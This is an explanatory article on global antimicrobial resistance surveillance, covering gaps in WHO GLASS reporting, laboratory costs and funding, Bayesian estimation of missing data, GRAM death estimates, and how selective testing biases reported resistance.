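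Some European data also fail to reach GLASS. EARS-Net and CAESAR together included 44 countries for 2024, but only 31 of WHO's European members appear in GLASS for 2023. The years differ and not all of the 44 are WHO members, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Rich countries can also drop out for a year. France has plenty of laboratories but sent ECDC almost no isolate-level data for 2023.

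Poverty matters much more for how much data each country sends. A May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, found that fairly similar numbers of countries in each income group reported bloodstream infections. However, low-income countries supplied only 0.6% of the blood samples, while middle-income countries supplied about a third and high-income countries about two-thirds. Yet an estimated two-thirds or so of deaths from bloodstream infections in 2021 were in low- and middle-income countries, though the estimates draw on very little data from the poorest ones.

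Surveillance also has gaps within the reporting countries. In 2019, about two-thirds of GLASS surveillance sites were hospitals and only 4% were outpatient facilities, although the OECD estimates that people acquire two-thirds of resistant infections outside hospital. In poorer countries, the reporting hospitals are often large and specialised, and receive patients after treatment has failed elsewhere.

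Between 2016 and 2023, the number of bloodstream infections with test results, relative to population, rose by a median of 20% a year. At that rate, a country would have about three and a half times as many results per person after seven years. The increase would come from laboratories testing more patients or from more hospitals joining.

### How complete the reports are

A country counts as a participant however little data it sends. Of the 104 countries that reported for 2023, only 48, about a quarter of WHO's members, told WHO that they had all the core components of a national surveillance system. These include quality checks for the national reference laboratory and the other laboratories in the network, and the use of international testing standards.

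WHO also scores how complete the data are, and the overall score for 2023 was 53.8%. The share of reporting countries that lacked at least one core component was also 53.8% (56 of 104), but this is a different measure. Knight, in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, explains that the completeness score reflects, among other things, how many of the four infection types a country covers and how much it reports about the patients.

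According to Dawn's *AMR data*, WHO judged Pakistan's data complete for types of infection and for clinical and demographic details, but weak on national coverage, which includes data on health infrastructure and on numbers of inpatients and outpatients. An analyst can therefore see which bacteria infected the patients and how old the patients were, but cannot tell how well those patients represent the rest of Pakistan.

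Countries with the least data also tend to report the most resistance. WHO found a correlation of −0.74 between a country's surveillance coverage and its median resistance percentage, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Some of this pattern may be real, since a country that cannot test patients is also likely to have trouble controlling infections and choosing the right drugs. Some of it must come from testing mainly severe cases in specialised hospitals, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much.

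### What a working laboratory needs

Suppose the woman with the fever had fallen ill near a district hospital in a low-income country. Her doctor can order a culture only if the hospital has a bottle for the blood, and the woman may have to pay for the test herself. The laboratory needs clean water, and it needs steady power because bacteria may not grow in an incubator that goes cold overnight. It also needs animal blood for the growth plates, antibiotic discs from a cold store and a technician who knows how to read the results. Somebody then has to enter the result in a record that a national institute can use.

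Iskandar, Molinier and colleagues (2021), in *Surveillance of antimicrobial resistance in low- and middle-income countries*, found weaknesses at almost every one of these points. Heat and humidity spoil reagents, and strict air freight rules can delay deliveries that must stay cold. Many laboratories are short of microbiologists, and their staff may struggle with testing guidelines that are mostly in English. Hospitals often lack the computer systems and trained staff to turn results into usable data.

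Fairly small losses at each step add up to a large one. Suppose that six things must go right:

1. The doctor orders a culture.
2. The patient can pay for it.
3. The hospital has a bottle.
4. The laboratory grows and identifies the bacteria.
5. The right discs are in stock.
6. Somebody records the result properly.

If each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of infections (0.8⁶) reach the national institute. Fixing one step completely would raise the share to 33%. A donor who buys a machine for the fourth step may therefore see little change in the data.

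The steps also affect one another. Iskandar and colleagues describe doctors who lose confidence in a laboratory because its results arrive late or leave out useful details, and who then rely on their own judgement or stop ordering tests. Fewer orders leave technicians with less practice and managers with less reason to buy reagents, so the service may get worse. In *Sustainable AMR Surveillance*, Painter, Limmathurotsakul and colleagues report that laboratories in poor settings are often both understaffed and underused, and that they have difficulty returning results before the average patient has gone home.

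Cost is a large part of the problem. Painter and colleagues estimate that routine bacteriology in such settings costs $11 to $31 per sample, compared with about $0.50 to $1.50 for a rapid malaria test. The cost per isolate is $105 to $304 because most samples grow nothing. These figures imply that only about one sample in ten yields an isolate, so most patients who pay for the test get a negative result.

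Health spending in low-income countries averaged about $41 per person in 2017, according to WHO estimates that Iskandar and colleagues cite. A single culture would cost between a quarter and three-quarters of that.

A mass spectrometer that identifies bacteria from their proteins saves 24 to 36 hours, but it costs about $350,000 to buy and more than $30,000 a year to maintain. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to design sturdier and cheaper machines for poor countries. Some cheaper aids exist, such as incubators that need no electricity and sterilisers that run on solar power. Laboratories in nine countries now use Antibiogo, a free application developed by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières to help technicians interpret susceptibility tests.

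### Laboratories in 14 African countries

Ondoa, Kapoor and colleagues in the Mapping Antimicrobial Resistance and Antimicrobial Use Partnership (MAAP) analysed the laboratory networks of 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, from local to national level, and published their findings on testing capacity in 2025. According to figures WHO draws from this work, only 1.3% of clinical laboratories do bacteriology, and only 18% of those have automated susceptibility testing. At those rates, a network of 10,000 laboratories would have 130 that do bacteriology, about 23 of them with an automated system.

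Knight combines the two percentages and reports that fewer than 0.3% of laboratories have both capabilities. But a laboratory can test susceptibility well with paper discs and no automated system, so the share that could take part in surveillance is probably closer to 1.3% than to 0.3%. WHO and Knight also apply the results to all of sub-Saharan Africa, although the study covered 14 countries and the others may be better or worse off.

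The 1.3% is a share of laboratories and is not a measure of how many patients have access to bacteriology. A bacteriology laboratory in a large city hospital may serve millions of people, while a small clinic's laboratory may do only a few simple tests. Patients' access depends on where the bacteriology laboratories are and whether other hospitals can send them samples.

MAAP proposes that bacteriology be available in at least half of clinical laboratories or within reach of at least 80% of the population. Meeting the first target would take a 38-fold increase in the share of laboratories that offer it, from 1.3% to 50%. The second looks much more realistic, since a country could place laboratories in its regional hospitals and pay for couriers. But a blood sample that spends two days in transit is less useful to the patient, even if the result still counts for surveillance.

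Drug companies and private laboratories also run surveillance networks, with high and consistent standards, but these do little to fill the gap. The South Centre found that about 7% of the 454,974 isolates in SENTRY, a private programme, came from 13 middle-income countries and none came from low-income countries. According to an account of its origins, the programme left out African countries mainly because commercial opportunities were limited and samples were difficult to collect. A company testing how well its drug works has little reason to pay for data from places where it will sell hardly any.

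### The 2026 country survey

Every year, WHO and the international agencies for food and farming, the environment, and animal health ask governments how far they have got with their plans against resistance. In 2026, 183 countries answered, or 94% of WHO's members. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that only 36% had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi. The target is for 80% of countries to have comprehensive testing by 2030.

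Most of the shortfall concerns fungi. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, gives the figures separately:

| What the reference laboratory can test | Countries | Share of the 183 |
|---|---|---|
| The selected bacteria | 131 | 72% |
| The selected fungi | 72 | 39% |
| Both | about 66 | 36% |

Nearly every country that can test the fungi can also test the bacteria, but about 65 countries can test only the bacteria. The share of countries that can test the bacteria is 72%, eight percentage points short of 80%. A reader who saw only the 36% might think bacterial testing is much less common than it is.

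But the survey measures the best laboratory in each country. Silvia Bertagnolio, who heads WHO's work on resistance surveillance, told reporters that this laboratory is typically in the capital. A country can answer yes even if its district hospitals cannot grow bacteria, so the 72% and the 1.3% from Africa can both be correct.

The survey is also a self-assessment by government officials, who may want to show progress to donors or other countries, or may not know what the laboratories can do. Unlike external quality assessment, it does not test the laboratories. But governments have a reason to admit weaknesses, since they can use a reported gap to ask for help. The answers are therefore probably most useful for finding out what countries say they lack.

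Comparing the survey with GLASS suggests that a lack of laboratories only partly explains the missing reports. If 131 countries can test the bacteria and only 101 members sent data for 2023, at least 30 capable countries sent none. The two figures are three years apart, and some of the 30 may have gained their laboratory or begun reporting since then. But a country with one good laboratory may still lack a working network, staff to combine the results or a government willing to share them. Just over half of the surveyed countries said they had systems to monitor antibiotic use and track resistance.

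### Who pays

Many more countries have a plan against resistance than have the money to carry it out. In the 2026 survey, 173 countries had a plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries said they had the necessary funding and had fully carried out their plan. According to Health Policy Watch, only 29% of countries had a costed and budgeted plan in 2024. The Quadripartite's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a report by the four agencies behind the survey, also found that national plans often lack clear priorities and dedicated funding.

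Painter and colleagues estimated what permanent surveillance would cost 129 low- and middle-income countries. They took the yearly cost of a surveillance site from an earlier study of Ethiopia, Kenya and Vietnam, and left out the first year because it includes set-up. They then worked out how many sites each country needs in two ways, one site per province or one per five million people, and used the lower number, with a minimum of five. Finally, they added 25% for animals and the environment and compared the total with what each government spends on health:

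- Total cost = number of sites × yearly cost per site × 1.25
- Burden = total cost / government health spending

| Burden | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Over 2% of government health spending | 46 |
| Over 5% | 28 |
| Over 10% | 17 |

The 17 countries in the last row are also counted in the rows above it. The median burden was 0.98% and the mean 4.02%, so surveillance is affordable for the typical country but very expensive for a minority. For comparison, low-income countries that get help from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, spent 3.3% of government health spending on immunisation in 2021. The 17 countries would each have to spend about three times that share on bacteriology.

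These estimates are rough. Wages and prices in Ethiopia, Kenya and Vietnam may be a poor guide to those elsewhere, and the number of sites is deliberately low. The model includes only five sites in each of 84 countries. It includes 31 in China, where the CHINET network already has 74 and the researchers' alternative method gives 282.

The real cost of good coverage could therefore be much higher. But the same laboratories also help doctors treat patients, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole cost to surveillance. Painter and colleagues also acknowledge that a high percentage can simply mean that a government spends very little on health.

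The researchers argue that rich countries should share the cost through a global fund, as they already do for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Resistant bacteria cross borders, so data from Laos can help doctors in both Laos and Germany. A fund could also buy reagents in bulk and negotiate lower prices from the few companies that dominate the market. The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that a fund for a single problem can pull staff and attention away from the rest of the health system, so a country might end up with good data on resistance but no money for the nurses who prevent infections.

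Donors have so far paid mostly through temporary programmes. The largest, the UK's Fleming Fund, has worked in 24 countries in Africa and Asia. Its grants typically support 4 to 10 human health sites and 1 to 3 animal laboratories in each country, or 96 to 240 human health sites in total. Painter and colleagues warned that countries might not be able to maintain the equipment after the support ended. They added that doctors take time to make full use of a new laboratory, so a donor may decide the money was wasted just before the data improve.

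That warning became relevant in July 2025, when the British government announced that it was cutting the Fund's money. In November the Fund published *Sustaining AMR surveillance beyond the Fleming Fund*, which analyses what helps and hinders countries in continuing the work. The South Centre's brief describes global health funding as stagnant and dedicated funding for resistance as shrinking. It advises poorer countries to present their laboratories as part of pandemic preparedness, so that they can apply to the Pandemic Fund and the Global Fund. This could keep many laboratories open, since the same incubators and technicians serve both purposes, but resistance surveillance would have to compete with other priorities in each application.

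President Trump added to the uncertainty in January 2025 when he ordered the United States to leave WHO, effective a year later. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has also been one of the main outside supporters of laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries, according to Iskandar and colleagues. GLASS's published participation figures stop at 2023, before the British and American decisions, so the low figure for the Americas must have other causes. Any loss of data from the cuts will appear only in later reports.

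### What the hospital gets back

Outside money cannot keep a laboratory running if the hospital doesn't find it useful. Suppose a hospital takes 300 blood cultures a month. At $11 to $31 each, they cost $3,300 to $9,300, and if one in ten is positive, they yield about 30 isolates. Results that come back in time may change the treatment of 30 seriously ill patients, but if they are only reported to the capital, the hospital spends thousands of dollars a month on a statistic published two years later.

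Limmathurotsakul (2025), in *Transitioning to people-centred antimicrobial resistance surveillance*, argues that the present system too often resembles the second case. Surveillance programmes focus on sending totals to international bodies and neglect the main purpose of a blood culture, which is to help treat a patient with suspected sepsis. Hospitals that gain little from the work have little reason to continue it when a donor stops funding it. He and his co-authors want each hospital to see and interpret its own results quickly, and to use them for treatment and local prescribing rules. They expect this to improve the global data too, because doctors who find cultures useful will order more of them.

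Hospitals in Thailand already use software that analyses their own data automatically, and Painter and colleagues credit it with better action against resistance in individual hospitals and at national level. This supports the argument, but Thailand is an upper-middle-income country with a good network of public laboratories. In a hospital with 15 isolates a year, the same software would produce percentages too imprecise to be useful. Local data are also misleading when doctors culture only the sickest patients, and a hospital without a data specialist may not notice the problem.

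Doctors need comparable figures from elsewhere to tell a local outbreak from a national trend, and standardised reporting provides them. It also helps donors see where laboratories are most needed, and governments need it to judge whether they are meeting the targets they set at the United Nations. WHO calls the resulting data a "common public health good", meaning that countries benefit from one another's reports.

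The two positions overlap a good deal, and Limmathurotsakul co-wrote the proposal for a global fund. If a hospital keeps its records electronically, the same record can guide treatment on the ward today and be counted in the national total at the end of the year. The positions conflict mainly over scarce staff time. Doctors on a ward need to know by tomorrow morning which drug will work, while reporting to GLASS also involves recording how many patients had a negative culture and whether each infection began in hospital. A laboratory with one technician should probably send results to the ward first, because doctors who don't get useful results will soon send fewer samples.

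The choice also affects how countries should fill the gaps in the meantime. WHO has proposed occasional national surveys of resistance in bloodstream infections, usually in 30 to 60 hospitals in larger countries. Such a survey costs less than permanent surveillance and, if the hospitals are a proper random sample, should represent a country's hospital patients better than whichever laboratories happen to report. But it leaves out people who never reach a hospital, and if the survey team takes its supplies when it leaves, doctors go back to treating patients without cultures until the next survey.

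## Estimating resistance from incomplete data

WHO publishes resistance percentages for whole regions, even for the Americas, where only a fifth of member states sent data for 2023. It uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results from those that countries did send. ECDC only needs to weight each country by its population, because nearly all its members report.

WHO's 2025 report drew on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. According to Knight, these came from 110 countries over the eight years from 2016 to 2023. WHO sorted them into 93 combinations of infection type, bacterium and antibiotic, such as urinary infections with *E. coli* tested against cefotaxime. The four infection types, eight bacteria and 22 antibiotics could form 704 combinations, but most make no medical sense because each bacterium causes only some of the infections and each drug treats only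 some of the bacteria.

### How the GLASS model works

Some corrections need only simple arithmetic. Suppose 20% of *E. coli* isolates from patients under 65 are resistant to a drug, as are 40% of those from older patients. A country sends 20 isolates from the younger group and 80 from the older one, so 36 of the 100 are resistant. If the country's age structure means the two groups should count equally, the adjusted figure is 30%.

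WHO now corrects for both age and sex, a change Knight links to her own research. She, Waterlow, Cooper and colleagues analysed EARS-Net records for 2015 to 2019 by age and sex in *Antimicrobial resistance prevalence in bloodstream infection in 29 European countries* (2024). They had to replace the countries' names with random codes because they lacked the national permissions to publish such detailed data.

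Simple reweighting fails when a group has only three isolates, or none, which happens often when analysts divide the data by country, year, age and sex. WHO therefore uses a Bayesian model, which combines the data with assumptions about how much countries, years and patient groups resemble one another, and produces a range of plausible values for each resistance percentage.

The model also includes what WHO calls surveillance coverage, the number of infections with test results per million people. This is not the same as ECDC's population coverage. A simplified model with these ingredients, though not WHO's exact specification, looks like this for one combination:

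- y ~ Binomial(n, p)
- log(p / (1 − p)) = C + T × year + A + S + b × log₁₀(tests per million people)
- C ~ Normal(regional mean, s²)

In the first line, n is the number of isolates tested in one country, year, age group and sex, y is the number that are resistant, and p is the underlying resistance percentage. The second line models p using a country's general level (C), its trend over time (T), the effects of age (A) and sex (S), and the amount of testing. It uses the logarithm of the odds so that p stays between 0 and 100%. The third line allows countries to differ from their regional mean, and s measures how widely they typically spread around it. Analysts estimate all the unknown quantities together.

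WHO estimates that 44.8% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections are resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, with a 95% credible interval of 39.3% to 50.4%. If the model and its assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true percentage is in that range, but the interval does not account for the possibility that they are wrong.

According to Knight, WHO also uses the link between testing and resistance to predict what countries might find if they tested more. Suppose resistance is 50% in a country with 100 tests per million people, and b is −0.5, so the log-odds of resistance fall by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in testing. At 1,000 tests per million, the model would predict resistance of 38%.

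That prediction holds only if the whole link is an effect of testing. If half of it exists because countries that test little also have more resistance, more testing would bring the figure down only to 44%. A single year of data is not enough to tell which is the case. Knight welcomes the attempt to adjust for testing but urges care in interpreting the results.

### How countries borrow from one another

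Estimating each country separately gives erratic figures for countries with few isolates, while pooling all the countries together hides the differences between them. *Bayesian multistate modelling of incomplete chronic disease burden data* (2021), a study of non-infectious diseases, describes a compromise called *partial pooling*. A hierarchical model combines an area's data with the average from other areas, and relies more on that average when the area's own data are weaker.

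Suppose the average resistance in a region is 20% and the model gives this average the same weight as 60 isolates. The estimate for a country is then:

- Estimate = (resistant isolates + 60 × 0.20) / (all isolates + 60)

The next table applies this to countries that all measured 50% resistance, and to one that measured nothing:

| Isolates tested | Resistant isolates | Measured percentage | Pooled estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
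|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 20% | 11–31% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 32% | 23–41% |
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 46% | 42–51% |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 50% | 49.5–50.4% |

The estimate for the country with 40 isolates moves 18 points towards the regional average, while the estimate for the country with 40,000 moves by less than a tenth of a point. The estimate for the country with no data is the regional average, with a wide uncertainty interval.

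The weight of 60 follows from how much countries in the region differ, and corresponds to a typical spread of about 5 percentage points around the average. If the spread were 15 points, the average would be much less informative about any one country, so it would count as only about six isolates. The country with 40 isolates would then get an estimate of 46% instead of 32%.

Partial pooling reduces the effect of chance, and across many countries it usually brings the estimates closer to the truth. It can still mislead for a particular country. If the country with 40 isolates has much worse hospitals than its neighbours, 50% may be correct and the model's 32% too low. If it has exceptionally good hospitals but took all 40 isolates from one intensive care unit, even 32% may be too high.

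The estimate also depends on which groups the analysts average over. *The Clinical Implications of Inappropriate Therapy in Community-Onset Urinary Tract Infections* compares ordinary and hierarchical estimates of the share of hospital patients' urinary infections that each treatment would cover. Under the hierarchical model, coverage for meropenem with an aminoglycoside rose from 93.4% to 95.1%, while already low figures for drugs such as ciprofloxacin fell further. The model probably pulled the estimates towards several averages, such as one for each bacterium, because shrinkage towards a single mean for all treatments would have lowered the highest figures and raised the lowest. The paper itself suggests that sparse data shrank towards the overall mean.

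### What "one in six" means

WHO's best-known finding is that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. This is based on a median of 17.2% across 93 adjusted percentages, one for each combination. The middle half of the combinations ranged from 3.5% to 39.5%.

A median of combinations is not a share of infections, because a rare infection counts as much as a common one. Imagine a world with only three combinations:

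- 900 infections, 45% resistant
- 90 infections, 20% resistant
- 10 infections, none resistant

The median is 20%, but 423 of the 1,000 infections (42%) are resistant. The median also depends on which drugs are included. If WHO added several last-resort antibiotics to which resistance is still rare, the median would fall without any change in the bacteria.

A low median across antibiotics can hide high resistance to individual drugs. For gonorrhoea, WHO puts median resistance at about 0.8%, because four of the six antibiotics on its list still work against more than 99% of the bacteria. But 12.6% of the bacteria resist azithromycin and 75% resist ciprofloxacin, so a patient who gets ciprofloxacin without a test for resistance will probably not be cured.

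The doctor treating the woman with *E. coli* in her blood needs the resistance rate for that bacterium and the chosen drug, preferably from nearby hospitals. The overall rate of one in six is almost useless for her case. Worldwide, 44.8% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections resist the cephalosporin her doctor chose, but only 2.4% resist imipenem. Rates also vary by region, and imipenem resistance is 17.5% in South-East Asia.

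The figure also leaves out everyone doctors did not test. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* stresses that the figure covers only infections captured by GLASS, and *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* points out that it does not measure how many people fall ill.

Many summaries claim more than the data support. *Public health round-up* reports the regional medians for South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean as one in three infections being "untreatable with first-line antibiotics". Geddes (2025), in *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns*, describes one in six infections as no longer responding to standard drugs. But the 93 combinations include second-choice and last-resort drugs as well as first-choice ones, and an infection that resists one drug can often be cured with another.

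### Which kinds of resistance are rising

WHO tracked 16 of the combinations from 2018 to 2023 and found that resistance had risen in more than 40% of them. Its summary lists seven clear increases:

| Bacterium and antibiotic | Infection | Relative rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae*, imipenem | Bloodstream | 15.3% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, imipenem | Urinary | 12.9% |
| Non-typhoidal *Salmonella*, ciprofloxacin | Gastrointestinal | 14.0% |
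| Non-typhoidal *Salmonella*, ciprofloxacin | Bloodstream | 9.4% |
| *E. coli*, imipenem | Bloodstream | 12.5% |
| *E. coli*, imipenem | Urinary | 8.5% |
| *Acinetobacter*, imipenem | Bloodstream | 5.3% |

These are relative increases, not percentage-point increases. At 15.3% a year, resistance doubles in about five years, so the 2023 figure of 16.7% for *K. pneumoniae* in blood implies roughly 8% in 2018. All seven increases involve either imipenem or ciprofloxacin. Cephalosporin resistance in *E. coli*, which is far more common than imipenem resistance, was stable worldwide.

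Knight considers the trends more revealing than the levels. When countries test more people, they should find more mild and susceptible infections, which lowers the resistance percentage. If the percentage rises anyway, bacteria are probably becoming more resistant.

This argument is good if the extra tests reach a broader group of patients. It fails if the new results come mainly from specialised hospitals that have just joined the network, or if one resistant strain has caused large outbreaks in the reporting hospitals. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* attributes to WHO the view that the biases are stable enough for monitoring trends. That view is hard to reconcile with WHO's finding that the number of test results for bloodstream infections per person grew by a median of 20% a year. The biases have probably changed, and Knight's argument holds only if they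 have shrunk.

### From resistance to deaths

The estimates of 1.14 million and 4.7 million deaths in 2021 come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, a partnership between the University of Oxford and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. GRAM published its first global estimates in a 2022 Lancet paper, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019*. Its second Lancet paper, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, followed in 2024 and added forecasts to 2050.

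GRAM's researchers combined datasets from collaborating hospitals and surveillance networks with published reports and systematic reviews, rather than relying on what governments choose to report. For the 2022 paper, they used 52.8 million isolates to estimate resistance in 88 combinations of bacterium and drug. They chose these by listing every medically relevant combination for which they had any data, then removing those with too little data to model. The 2024 paper covers 84.

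The calculation has many stages, which come down to this:

1. Estimate how many people die of or with sepsis in each country, by age and sex.
2. Divide those deaths among types of infection, such as pneumonia.
3. Divide the deaths from each type among the bacteria that cause it.
4. Estimate what percentage of each bacterium resists each group of antibiotics.
5. Estimate how much resistance raises a patient's risk of dying.
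6. Combine these estimates to calculate the deaths linked to resistance.

GRAM then estimates deaths by comparing the real world with two hypothetical ones. Deaths *attributable* to resistance are those that would have been avoided if every resistant infection had been a susceptible one, and deaths *associated* with resistance are those that would have been avoided if the patients with resistant infections had had no infection.

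Suppose 1,000 patients have the same bloodstream infection and 400 of them have a resistant strain. The risk of death is 20% with a susceptible strain and 30% with a resistant one.

- Deaths associated with resistance: 400 × 0.30 = 120
- Deaths expected if those strains had been susceptible: 400 × 0.20 = 80
- Deaths attributable to resistance: 120 − 80 = 40

In GRAM's estimates for 2021, attributable deaths are about 24% of associated deaths. By a simple calculation, this would mean that resistance raises the risk of death by about a third. Quoting the 4.7 million associated deaths as the number of people killed by resistance makes the problem look four times as large as GRAM's stricter measure does.

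An error in the resistance percentage also causes an error in the estimated deaths. In the example, a total of 240 of the 1,000 patients die. GRAM estimates total deaths separately from resistance, so that total would stay the same if the true resistance percentage were 30% instead of 40%. Associated deaths would then be 94 instead of 120, and attributable deaths 31 instead of 40, so the 40% estimate would make both figures about 28% too high.

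GRAM's published range for attributable deaths in 2021 is 1.00 to 1.28 million, or about 12% either side of the central estimate. If bias in who gets tested is widespread, the true figure could easily fall outside that range. It is less certain whether the estimate is too high or too low overall. GRAM may overstate resistance in countries that test only severe cases, but it also leaves out some pathogen-drug combinations for lack of data, which lowers its total.

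Differences in laboratory standards add to the uncertainty. The 2024 paper reports that two-thirds of the resistance datasets gave only a laboratory's interpretation, not a measured value, and that the use of different guidelines may have introduced bias. For the rest, the researchers could classify MICs using CLSI's 2023 breakpoints. They counted both intermediate (I) and resistant results as "non-susceptible". This conflicts with EUCAST's new definition of I, which covers infections that a higher dose should cure. Unless the researchers reclassified such results, GRAM's percentages will be higher than ECDC's for some drugs, even with identical data.

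### The forecast of 39 million deaths

GRAM forecasts 39 million deaths attributable to resistance between 2025 and 2050 if current trends continue. That is an average of 1.5 million a year, about a third more than in 2021. For 2050 alone, it forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths and 8.22 million associated deaths.

A review commissioned by the British government had earlier made a more famous forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth objected in 2016 that it projected future scenarios from unreliable estimates of the present burden. GRAM has far more data and puts attributable deaths much lower, which supports their doubts. But part of their objection also applies to GRAM, because its forecast starts from an estimate of the present burden and carries forward any errors in it.

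The worldwide total also combines opposite trends. GRAM estimates that between 1990 and 2021 deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. An ageing population can therefore raise the total even while hospitals get better at preventing infections in children. The forecast does not imply that each bacterium will become steadily more resistant.

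### Selection that nobody recorded

A model can correct for differences between patients only if somebody recorded them. Take again the 1,000 *E. coli* bloodstream infections, where 200 are resistant and the first drug fails in 240 patients. Suppose one hospital treats all these patients and takes cultures from those 240 but from only a tenth of the other 760.

| Patients | Infections | Tested | Resistant among tested |
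|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed | 240 | 240 | 160 |
| Treatment worked | 760 | 76 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 316 | 164 |

The hospital reports 52% resistance (164 / 316), although the true figure is 20%. If it recorded whether treatment had failed, an analyst could count each patient in the second row ten times and get (160 + 40) / 1,000 = 20%. Without that record, the analyst can adjust only for age and sex. If treatment fails equally often in men and women, old and young, resistance will be about 52% in every group, and reweighting the groups won't change the result.

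If the hospital tested only patients whose treatment failed, it would report 67% resistance. Even with the record, no one could work out how many of the other 760 infections were resistant. The analyst needs at least some results from every kind of patient.

Collecting more isolates would not remove the bias either. If 1,000 hospitals tested in the same way, they would send 316,000 isolates and the interval around 52% would become very narrow. Partial pooling would then barely change the figure, because it gives the most weight to the countries with the most data. Pooling with neighbouring countries would not remove the bias if doctors there also waited for treatment to fail.

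*Increased Incidence of Antimicrobial-Resistant Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infections, United States, 2004–2016* describes the same limit in a country with good laboratories. The researchers used a Bayesian hierarchical model to smooth the figures for states and years with few or no results. They thought this improved the estimates, but warned that unmeasured bias and uncertainty from combining surveillance systems whose records they could not link remained.

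Statisticians call selection *non-ignorable* when the chance of being sampled depends on the outcome even among people who look the same in the records. Martinez, West and Andridge discuss ways to measure the resulting bias in *Survey Statistician* (2026), a publication of the International Association of Survey Statisticians. For resistance, a simple formula shows how strong the selection would have to be to produce a given error. If a hospital is k times as likely to test a resistant infection as a susceptible one, then:

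- Measured odds of resistance = k × true odds of resistance

In the hospital that tests only after treatment fails, k is 8, because treatment fails in 80% of resistant infections and 10% of susceptible ones. The true odds of resistance are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 8 gives odds of 2, which correspond to the 67% that the hospital reports. An analyst cannot calculate k from the tested patients alone, but can consider whether the value needed to explain a difference is believable.

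### Why weak surveillance goes with high resistance

Across 95 countries, surveillance coverage and reported resistance in bloodstream infections have a correlation of −0.74, so differences in coverage statistically account for about 55% of the variation in reported resistance between countries. An index of access to essential health services has a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.77, and accounts for about 59%. Countries with good access to health care also tend to have good laboratories, so these correlations cannot separate the two explanations.

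WHO officials give both explanations. Yvan Hutin, who directs WHO's work on resistance, argues that people with less access to good care are more likely to suffer from resistant infections, and he and his colleagues also warn of biased sampling (*WHO: Antimicrobial resistance is widespread globally and increasing*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota).

Weak laboratories can also make resistance worse. A doctor who cannot find out which drug will work may prescribe a carbapenem as a precaution. OUCRU (2025), a clinical research unit with a team in Indonesia, describes this as a vicious cycle in which limited testing allows resistance to spread.

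To check the GLASS results, Raph Hamers and Gilbert Lazarus of OUCRU led systematic reviews of studies published between 2018 and 2023. The studies often found more resistance than GLASS did. WHO takes this as support for its finding that resistance is high, but thinks the published figures are probably higher because researchers tend to collect data in specialised hospitals. Knight notes that the studies have the same biases as the surveillance data. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

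The formula for k gives a better idea of what selective testing could explain. The last column of this table shows how much stronger the selection of resistant bloodstream infections would have to be in a region than worldwide, if the underlying resistance were the same in both:

| Bacterium and antibiotic | Region | Regional percentage | Global percentage | Extra selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
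| *S. aureus*, meticillin | Eastern Mediterranean | 50.3% | 27.1% | 2.7 times |
| *K. pneumoniae*, cefotaxime | Africa | 77.8% | 55.2% | 2.8 times |
| *E. coli*, third-generation cephalosporins | Africa | 70.7% | 44.8% | 3.0 times |
| *K. pneumoniae*, imipenem | South-East Asia | 41.2% | 16.7% | 3.5 times |
| *E. coli*, imipenem | South-East Asia | 17.5% | 2.4% | 8.6 times |

WHO has already adjusted these percentages, so selective testing could explain the differences only through bias that WHO's model did not remove. A factor of about three is possible where doctors order cultures mainly after treatment fails, although the simulated cut in testing at the Thai hospital was equivalent to a factor of only 1.7 for *E. coli*. Selective testing could therefore explain much of the first four differences, and perhaps all of some of them.

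Selective testing is much less likely to explain the high imipenem resistance of *E. coli* in South-East Asia. Some laboratories there may test imipenem only on isolates that already resist cephalosporins. If those made up 60% of all isolates, roughly the share that WHO estimates for urinary infections in the region, the 17.5% of tested isolates that resist imipenem would be 10.5% of the total, still more than four times the global figure. Carbapenem-resistant *E. coli* is probably far more common in South-East Asia than in most of the world, even if the exact percentage is too high.

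The size of the bias matters more for treatment with some drugs than with others. If the true cephalosporin resistance of *E. coli* in Africa were 45% instead of 71%, a cephalosporin alone would still be a poor first choice for a patient with sepsis. But if a committee would keep a drug at 10% resistance and replace it at 30%, bias could easily lead it to make the wrong choice.

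## Joining human, animal and food data

The hospital that found resistant *E. coli* in the woman's blood has no record of where she caught the strain. She may have caught it from a relative, a hospital ward or undercooked chicken. Farmers give animals many of the same kinds of antibiotics that doctors give people, and resistant bacteria can travel from farms to people through meat, direct contact or manure that washes into rivers. Before a government limits antibiotics on farms, it needs data on resistance in animals and food as well as in hospitals. Public health agencies call this joint view of people, animals, food and the environment *One Health*.

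The government can't just add the two sets of results. If 100 of 1,000 isolates from chickens and 200 of 1,000 isolates from patients are resistant, the pooled figure of 15% isn't the resistance rate for either group, and it can't be used to work out how many of the patients caught their bacteria from chickens.

### Healthy animals and sick people

EU law sets out which animals countries must sample through 2027. Countries sample pigs and calves in odd years and poultry in even years. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) analyses the results and publishes them with ECDC's data on people. EFSA and ECDC's *The European Union Summary Report on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) covers 2023 and 2024.

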